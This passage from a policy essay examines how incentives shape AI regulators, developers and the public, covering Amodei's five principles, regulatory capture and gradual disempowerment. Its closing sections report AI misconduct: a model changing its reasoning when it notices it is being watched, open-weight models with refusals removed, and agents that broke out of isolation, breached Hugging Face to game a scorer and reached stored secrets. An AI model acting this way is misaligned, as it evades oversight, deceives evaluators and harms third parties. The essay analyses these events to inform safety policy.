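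A fund like this can influence legislators it never spends money against, because they can see what happened to a colleague. The AI companies are funding opposite sides, so the spending does not show that the industry has bought a single policy. It does give legislators a reason to care what rich AI companies on either side think.

### Who gets the blame?

A regulator that approves a product that kills people can expect blame from the victims' families, but it gets less blame for delaying a product that would have saved lives, because the people who die waiting seldom find out. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter American drug laws passed in 1962 had more than halved the number of new medicines and had harmed patients more than they helped them.

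Fear of blame can greatly distort an official's decision. Suppose a new AI model would bring the public $500m of benefits, and an accident would cost $10bn. Releasing it is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is below 5%. But if the official who decides expects credit worth $10,000 to her for approving the model, and counts the blame for an accident as a personal loss of $2m, she will approve it only if the chance is below 0.5%. The table shows how her limit changes if politicians reward approval, or if people may not connect an accident with her decision.

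| Credit for approving the model | People always trace an accident to her | People trace it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Approves below 0.5% | Approves below 1% |
| $200,000 | Approves below 10% | Approves below 20% |

The official is far too strict when she gets little credit and too lenient when she gets a lot, though she is equally honest and well informed in every case.

Drug regulators' incentives have changed over time. AIDS patients who protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 drew attention to the harm caused by slow approvals, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and gave it deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, although agency staff disputed their data.

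AI policy currently seems closer to the bottom row. American law does not require an official to approve a frontier model before release, so no official can be blamed for approving a harmful one. Delay hurts a few rich companies, which notice it at once, and governments that want growth and a lead over rivals. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI", meaning an agency as slow as the offices that issue American driving licences.

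Britain's government has similar mixed motives. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a new global code on AI, while his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law stood in the way. A government that argues this way can claim to be cautious without delaying any AI development.

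A serious accident that people could easily trace to one model would probably restore the usual pattern, in which regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Officials might then refuse models that were worth the risk. An agency set up before such an accident therefore needs protection from pressure to approve models, and after one it may need protection from pressure to refuse them.

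### The dispute over Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to bind frontier developers by law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
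2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
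5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for these thresholds.

The power to block would be subject to a defined procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). States could set stricter rules in most areas, and developers would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the law.

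Critics quickly accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that such rules would let companies with many lawyers write the law and shut out everyone else. Karpf had objected in September that Amodei wanted the government to make everyone adopt testing practices that Anthropic already used. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, adds that many potential evaluators have personal or financial ties to the company. That concern deserves an answer despite its source, and a law could respond by requiring evaluators to disclose such ties.

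Small companies would avoid most of these costs. Diario TI reports that the principles apply only to frontier companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's more detailed framework from June covered only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earned over $500m a year from AI or spent over $1bn a year on AI research. A defence of Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, argues that slowing only the best models helps challengers catch up.

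Whether the waiting period would protect incumbents depends on how Congress drafted it. If only models that advanced the frontier had to wait, a rival three months behind could close much of the gap during a 90-day wait. If every frontier developer had to wait after each big improvement, everyone would slow down and the leader would keep its lead, so the charge of protecting incumbents is much stronger against this version.

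Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and make it harder for rivals to train models on the outputs of American ones. These measures would most directly hurt Anthropic's competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that competing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese and cheaper to use. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the site that many developers' safety fears were genuine, but that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel".

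Other critics think the principles would do too little. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet test a model reliably enough to judge its future dangers, so official approval might merely reassure people about dangerous work. Better drafting could address Yoon's objection more easily than theirs, since a longer waiting period does not help if evaluators don't know what to look for.

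Anthropic's lobbying has made the critics more suspicious. In October Politico obtained a bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from the summer by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Anthropic's draft overrode more state law, gave regulators far less power to write rules, and weakened the government's authority to shut a model down in an emergency, though it gave auditors better access to information.

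Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some ideas because they were too new to put into legal language. He said the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, and promised to make clearer that states would keep important powers, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi). Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI first called the draft fairly reasonable, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay, he said he would judge Anthropic by whether it supported a strong bill that did what Amodei described. This is a sensible test, because a company can support an essay without committing to any legislation.

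### Who would keep the regulator honest?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This overstates the gap, because a defined procedure, state laws and continued liability would all limit the damage from one bad federal decision. But they would not give officials a reason to make good decisions, and Le Pogam is right that influence over an agency with power over training would be valuable.

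Politicians might want that influence as much as companies do. In early 2026 the Department of War ended a contract with Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from at least some uses of Claude. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk noted that governments usually reserve this label for companies such as Huawei, which he described as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

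An administration that treated a developer this way over a contract might also use a safety law to punish it. Bullock argued, about the October draft, that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic therefore has a respectable reason to want weak powers, besides the selfish one of fearing regulation. Requiring a court to approve any order to block a model would address the fear of abuse, but it could be too slow if the model were already causing harm.

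### A rule can help its sponsor and still reduce harm

Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for a coalition of moral campaigners and people who profit from a rule. It comes from American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both churches and illegal sellers. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, warns that sincere campaigners can lead lawmakers to focus on harms and controls, and that companies then shape the resulting rules to their advantage.

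In the worked example, a rule requiring high care cost the developer $30m more than basic care and saved society $60m overall. Suppose the same rule also kept out a rival, so customers paid the developer an extra $50m. The developer would then gain $20m and lobby for the rule. Customers would have good reason to complain, but the $50m would be a transfer from them to the developer and would not cancel the safety benefit. Society would lose the sales that higher prices prevented and the products the rival would have invented. The rule would still be worth having if those losses came to $20m, but not if they came to $100m.

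One way to test Amodei's proposals is to ask whether each would reduce harm if it applied only to Anthropic. Risk assessments and outside testing probably would, so the extra costs they impose on rivals are a side effect. Chip controls would do nothing in that case. The safety argument for them depends on Amodei's claim that a larger American lead would give developers time to be careful. Developers would have to spend that time on care instead of racing one another, which his other principles are supposed to ensure. Without those principles, the companies would still get most of the commercial benefit of chip controls, but the public would get little of the safety benefit.

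### What would change a regulator's incentives?

A regulator with independent funding need not fear losing income after an unpopular decision. A levy on frontier developers, like the one that could pay for AI auditors, could fund the regulator regardless of what it decided. Developers could not avoid paying by switching to another agency, the way banks switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress could still cut the agency's budget after a call from an important donor, so fixing the budget for several years would be safer.

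Limits on moving between agencies and industry reduce what officials can gain by favoring a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But these limits also make recruitment harder. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Someone earning $80,000 at an agency who had to wait a year before taking such a job would give up about $320,000, and many good engineers would never apply. A long ban therefore needs to come with much higher public salaries.

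An agency with its own technical staff would depend less on what companies choose to disclose. In late July 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. Officials could learn this without relying on the company's account. Who pays the experts also matters. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that having more technical experts in legislators' offices, some of them funded by industry, made the strictest rules less likely. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel similarly notes that borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but encourages people to move back and forth between government and industry.

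Requiring an agency to publish its reasons for approving a model makes it riskier for an official to do a favour, because journalists and courts can later compare those reasons with what happened. Love's study suggests a weakness, since he thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. Published reasons would be more useful if the agency also had to estimate what the public lost from each delay and publish any staff advice it had rejected. The estimates would reveal the otherwise hidden losses from refusal, and publishing the advice would make it harder to overrule a worried engineer quietly.

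Capture is harder when several regulators oversee the same company, because the company has to win over all of them. Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many private regulators would resist capture for this reason, though they did not include capture in their model. If a company had a 30% chance of capturing each of two independent regulators, it would have only a 9% chance of capturing both. But if each regulator had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would block it.

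American banking offers unusually good evidence because federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same state-licensed banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they cared more about the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained their leniency, so limits on taking such jobs would probably not have fixed it. Comparing the two supervisors' ratings also revealed the leniency, which neither set of ratings could have shown alone.

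Overlapping regulators protect the public only if a developer must satisfy all of them. If it can choose its regulator, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did, regulators have a reason to attract it by being lenient. Amodei's November proposal would keep a second set of regulators by letting states go beyond federal law. The bill that Anthropic showed to Congress in October would have removed some of the states' powers.

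## What incentives does the public have, and what power does it hold?

Voters elect the legislators who decide a regulator's budget and powers. People can also affect AI developers directly, as customers, workers, neighbours and litigants. Whether they press for safety depends on what they stand to gain or lose, which varies widely from person to person.

### Who is the public?

People who use AI want better products soon, while workers whose jobs it threatens may want them later or not at all. Savers often own shares in AI companies through their pensions, so they gain when those companies profit. People living near data centres may put up with noise and heavy demand for water and electricity, though their local government may collect more tax.

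People abroad sometimes bear burdens so that others can benefit. Harvard Political Review's *Incentives First* describes Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour sifting through material about child sexual abuse, suicide and torture to help make ChatGPT's answers safer. These workers could not vote in the country that regulates OpenAI.

Most people belong to several of these groups, and many have noticed little effect from AI so far. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported a January survey of 1,005 registered voters, in which 26% said AI had helped them, 20% said it had harmed them and 53% said it had made little difference. Among voters under 30, 45% said it had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them.

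A single policy can divide these groups. Suppose a law delayed a new model by six months for more testing, and this lowered the chance of a $4tn disaster by one percentage point. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, the disaster would cost each person $500, so the lower risk is worth $5 each. The table adds this $5 to the other effects on four invented people.

| Person | Other effects of the delay | Total |
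|---|---|---|
| An American user who would get $10 a month more from the new model than she pays for it | Loses $60 | Loses $55 |
| An American worker who must take a job paying $1,500 a month less once the model arrives | Gains $9,000 | Gains $9,005 |
| An American saver with $2,000 in the developer's shares, which fall by 1% | Loses $20 | Loses $15 |
| A farmer in Malawi who would not use the model | None | Gains $5 |

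If the model would have 300 million such users and the developer is worth $1tn, the delay costs users $18bn and shareholders $10bn. The lower risk of disaster is worth $40bn, so the delay is worthwhile overall. The worker's gain roughly cancels out, because her employer pays for it. But the American user and saver would each lose money from the delay, and most of the people who gain from it have no vote in the United States.

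People not yet born would probably favour the delay most strongly. They would still get any new medicine if it arrived six months later, but they could lose everything in a permanent disaster.

### Why a shared interest may produce little pressure

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Each member benefits from success whether or not she helped, and her contribution hardly changes the result. Suppose a campaign for the six-month delay asks supporters for $20 each, and each $20 raises the chance of success by one in a million. The farmer's expected return is a tiny fraction of a cent. Even the worker, who would gain $9,005, has an expected return of less than one cent.

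Strong feelings are therefore not enough to organise a large group. Olson thought such groups succeed mainly when they can compel people to contribute or offer something that only members receive, such as a trade union's help in a dispute with a manager. Small groups organise more easily, which is one reason a few AI companies can outmatch millions of customers.

Anthony Downs made a related argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose electing the better candidate on AI is worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Voting correctly is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so she has no selfish reason to spend an evening comparing two AI bills. Economists call this rational ignorance.

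The calculation changes if a voter cares about other people. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, her vote is worth an average of $3,300 to the country. If she values other people's gains even a twentieth as much as her own, she has a good reason to read the bills. Downs's argument explains why many people know little about AI policy, but it doesn't explain why some put so much effort into it.

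Customers cannot see how well a developer guards against rare catastrophes, and even a safety label would help less than one might expect, because a customer who paid for the precaution would see nearly all the benefit go to strangers. A safer car protects its buyer in a crash, but someone who switches to a safer AI developer can still be hurt by an accident at the old one.

### What Americans tell pollsters

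Most Americans say they want more caution with AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported a survey of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the November 2026 elections. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

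Poll answers about who should regulate AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) contrasted government regulation with companies regulating themselves. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) also offered an independent third party as an option. The survey in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) asked about each body's responsibility separately.

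| Survey | People surveyed | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% said yes |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,840 American voters | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent third party 26% |
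| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How much responsibility should each body have? | "A great deal": technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |

These results are compatible because people can hold companies responsible for safety and still want the government to check on them. But in the January Fox News survey, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

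Some headline figures sound stronger than they are. Verasight's 91% includes everyone who wanted any regulation, while 57% wanted "significant" regulation. In the May survey, 80% put protecting public interests ahead of promoting innovation, but few people would say they oppose the public interest, and the question, as Fox reported it, mentioned no downside to caution. The user who would lose $55 from a six-month delay might answer differently if she knew about that loss.

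Survey respondents can also easily threaten a politician over one issue. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 61% of Democrats said they would be less inclined to back a Democratic member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, December 2025).

Voters weigh AI against other issues at an election. In May 2026, 77% of voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But when exit pollsters that November asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). A legislator who disappoints people on AI may therefore lose few votes over it. AI matters more to an election when it becomes part of a larger issue, as data centres have through electricity bills.

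### How the public can change other people's incentives

Voters have already punished officials over data centres. In November 2025, Georgians replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres' power demands featured prominently. Voting for safer AI models is harder, because few Americans in the AP-NORC survey thought either main party was better at handling AI. If voters see little difference between the parties on AI, neither is likely to lose many votes over it.

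Communities can refuse permission to build data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to its water and power use. Olson would expect such a campaign to succeed, since the harm is visible and falls on a fairly small group. By November 2026 large majorities of American voters opposed having a data centre built in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But a refusal mostly changes where a company builds. After the vote, Tucson's developer pursued the project outside the city's control. Widespread refusals could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they would not make anyone test a model more thoroughly.

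Customers can make a company change a product within days when they dislike something they can see. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In August, it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and so many users complained that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. Those users were asking for a familiar personality rather than a safer product.

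Lawsuits can get round Olson's collective action problem, because in a class action lawyers organise thousands of people in return for a share of the money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, or about $3,000 a book, over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could show which books the company had taken, but people who face only a higher risk of a future disaster usually have no comparable evidence to show a court.

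Workers can withhold their labour. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they cannot use AI-generated text to undermine a writer's credit. The writers had a union, and the studios could not yet make good scripts without them.

### What if states and companies no longer needed people's work?

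Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could take this kind of power away from nearly everyone. Their shared argument has four steps:

1. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition would push companies and states to use it.
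3. They would then have less reason to invest in people or to give them what they want.
4. Votes and legal rights would not fully make up for the loss, because people would also have less money, fewer ways to resist and less influence over those who make the rules.

The first step has good historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people as they came to rely on them for taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

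The second step is a forecast that AI will compete with people at nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, or if some important work still needs people, workers keep some of their bargaining power.

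Invented figures can illustrate the third step. Suppose a state spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000. If the state takes 30% of that gain in tax, it gets back $15,000, which is more than it spent. If competition from AI cuts the gain to $20,000, the schooling is still worth twice what it costs, but the state gets back only $6,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop funding the schooling, though one that answered to parents would probably continue.

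The fourth step is the most disputed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot count on one institution to correct another. A company that replaces its workers with AI can use the profits to lobby the state and influence public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. This can happen without anyone planning it and with every AI system doing what its operator intended, so solving AI alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

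### Lessons from countries rich in oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many have neglected their people. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has mineral deposits worth trillions of dollars, nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

But rentier states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, down from 263. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, therefore wrongly includes Oman among countries where most citizens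 live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers in states like Oman spent generously on welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt. This partly supports the argument about incentives, since the rulers had a selfish reason to provide welfare. But it also shows that a state can serve people whose taxes it does not need. Drago and Laine reply that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have little to fear from a revolt.

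Norway is the most hopeful case. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and the country's oil fund held more than $1.7tn when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic avoided this.

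The comparison with AI is imperfect in both directions. Oil supplies only part of Norway's income, so the country still needs its people to work and has never faced the full problem. But AI would arrive in many countries that are already democracies, whereas much of the world's oil was found in countries that were not. The evidence from oil suggests that good institutions can survive if people build them before the wealth arrives, and that attempts to build them afterwards are unlikely to succeed.

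Even if every country shared its AI wealth with its citizens, as Norway does with its oil money, some people would be left out. A country with no AI companies of its own might have little to tax when its workers lost their jobs.

### Would elections, law or ownership protect people?

Retired people show that voters can do well without working. They pay relatively little tax on wages, yet most rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. This is strong evidence that elections give people influence even when they don't work. It isn't conclusive, because today's workers expect to retire and want the system to last, and a population in which hardly anyone worked would have few such workers.

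Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls democracy impotent against AI in a capitalist society, because free elections have long existed alongside great inequalities of power. That claim is too sweeping, since Norwegians kept control of their oil money largely through democratic institutions, and Georgia's voters removed two officials over electricity bills.

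Legal rights can protect people even after they lose their bargaining power, as they already protect children. But rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them, and legislators can change the law, so it makes sense to pass protections while governments still need people. This is the best argument in *Position* for taxing AI early.

People could also live on what they own. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI that can replace workers would make factories, data centres and other capital more important than labour. This would help people who already own capital and leave others with few ways to acquire it.

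Even owners might lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If someone's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after ten years she is 63% richer, but her share of the economy has fallen by about three-quarters. She could largely avoid this by owning shares in the fastest-growing companies, as the aristocrats might have done by selling land to buy factories. But she would still rely on the state to respect her property.

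### Giving the public a share of the profits

Benefit-sharing schemes would give people an income from AI that did not depend on their work. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that developers commit in advance to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial fraction of the world's output. Governments could instead tax AI companies, or buy shares in them through a public fund like Norway's.

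Such payments can be insecure. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each year, like other spending. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits lasted only six years.

Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution may worsen the political problem, because people would live on payments from a state that no longer depends on them. Giving people shares would leave them more independent, but they might sell too early, as many Russians did with the vouchers they received when the government privatised state companies in the 1990s.

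A stake in AI profits might also make the public tolerate more risk. In the worked example of a developer choosing between basic and high care, high care reduced the developer's expected profit by $30m and outsiders' expected losses by $90m. If everyone in the world owned an equal share of the developer, they would together give up $30m in expected profit and avoid $90m in expected losses. They would still want high care, but their net benefit from it would fall from $90m to $60m.

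The result changes if the people who receive the profits are not the people who bear the harm. Suppose the citizens of one country owned the whole developer but would suffer only 20% of the outside losses. High care would cost them $30m and save them $18m, so they would prefer basic care, and their government would have public support for allowing it. People also notice dividends more easily than prevented accidents, so even those who would gain from high care might object to a smaller dividend.

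A public fund could reduce this temptation by investing in many industries, so that an AI accident would hurt its other holdings. It could also pay people a fixed amount regardless of AI profits. Neither change would make a national fund take account of harm abroad. A worldwide scheme would do that better, but the governments best placed to finance it would have to send much of the money to people who cannot vote for them.

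## What can incentives tell us about whether advanced AI will be safe?

If pay, liability, audits and regulation all worked as intended, a developer would have to pay for all the harm its AI systems caused, which would give it good reason to be careful. But careful companies still have accidents, and the safety of its systems would also depend on how dangerous the technology is and how well the people building it understand it.

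### The example of driverless cars

The best case for relying on incentives comes from driverless cars. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Uber's driverless unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise and Tesla were more aggressive than Waymo. Cruise lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though their eventual effect on the company was still unclear.

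Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo succeeded partly because of safety. People can easily trace a crash to the company that built the car, the company's reputation suffers at once, and regulators can take away its licence. They expect similar pressures on many other uses of AI, because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Where those pressures are too weak, they expect regulation to make up the difference.

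Four companies are a small sample. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is also much richer than Uber or Cruise's owner, General Motors, which may help to explain both its patience and its survival. Still, the account is plausible, and one can make the same argument about frontier AI: a serious accident would ruin the developer that caused it, so developers will take enough care to prevent one. That conclusion requires four premises:

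1. The people making the decisions judge the risk correctly.
2. A method of reducing the risk exists.
3. The incentives bind everyone who could cause the harm.
4. Errors show up while people can still correct them.

### Do decision-makers judge the risk correctly?

Cruise faced much the same incentives as Waymo and chose badly. According to Scientific American, it valued fast development and expansion over safety and had no chief safety officer. It often talked about safety but apparently gave it low priority in important decisions. Losing its licence took Cruise off the road, but only after its carelessness had done harm.

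Even with a perfect incentive, a developer can take too little care if it underestimates the risk. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay for the whole $10bn loss would choose high care, because spending another $40m on precautions would reduce its expected losses by $100m. If it thought accidents were only a fifth as likely as they were, it would expect a reduction of just $20m and would stay at basic care. A court would have to charge it more than $20bn, twice the actual harm, to make it choose high care.

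Estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be several times too high or too low. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will turn against humanity catastrophically at "5 or 15 or 30 percent". The highest figure is six times the lowest, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which is closest.

### Is there a method that works?

An incentive to take care achieves little if nobody knows which precautions would help. Suppose no precaution could change the 4% chance of a $10bn accident. A developer liable for the full loss would rightly spend nothing on precautions. It would still have a reason to pay for research, and it would hold back any model that it expected to earn less than the expected loss of $400m. Strong incentives can therefore prevent harm from a technology that nobody can make safe by stopping its release, but a model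 expected to earn $1bn would still be released.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would go badly if anyone soon built superhuman AI with anything like modern methods. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he and co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that today's alignment techniques will at some point stop working, and that a model would then be powerful enough to ignore its instructions.

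There is some evidence that current methods work on current models. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra went against its instructions or limits in 3.4% of outcomes, down from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in tests of Astra's ability to evade oversight, OpenAI also found its written reasoning harder to monitor, because the model began to recognise when someone was watching and changed its explanations. Since models may recognise tests, part of a measured improvement could come from models behaving better only when observed.

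### Do the incentives bind everyone?

Suppose ten developers could cause a catastrophe. Nine each have a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9%, and making the nine careful developers perfectly safe would lower it only to 5%.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the hacking abilities of its own systems. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, from which third parties have removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the site that this lets a model answer questions it would previously have refused, but does not make it more capable. A fine on the original developer would not restore the refusals in copies that people already have.

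Developers outside the United States may have their own incentives to work on AI safety. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study AI alignment and the risks of more capable systems, according to Reuters, as cited by Tom's Hardware.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and screening purchases of materials for biological weapons does not require knowing which model advised the buyer. These defences work even when a developer is careless, so safety depends less on incentives reaching everyone. They would help less against a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for.

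### Do errors show up in time?

A car crash is visible at once and rarely kills many people, so regulators can learn from one crash before the next. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where companies have arguably neglected safety. Researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation systems cause, so the companies have faced less pressure to change them.

They also acknowledge that the threat of bankruptcy would be little comfort if a company were so powerful that it "might take down civilization with it". They consider such concentrated power a larger problem than accidents, and want policies that spread power and make society more resilient.

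Governments also take time to respond. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that officials who wait for unmistakable evidence of risk will probably begin too late, because an agency needs years to acquire expertise. They suggest that governments build the capacity to regulate now and decide later how strict to be. Better reporting and more expert officials would help people notice small failures, but wouldn't help them notice a problem that showed no visible sign before it caused a catastrophe.

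### What failed at OpenAI in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models bypassed controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

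OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

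Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

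The failure to judge the risk correctly is the clearest of the four. OpenAI had selfish reasons to prevent the attack, since the agents also gained access to 956 secrets stored on its own systems. A heavier penalty would have done little to convince staff who did not think the alarm was serious, but it might have led the company to build better monitoring beforehand.

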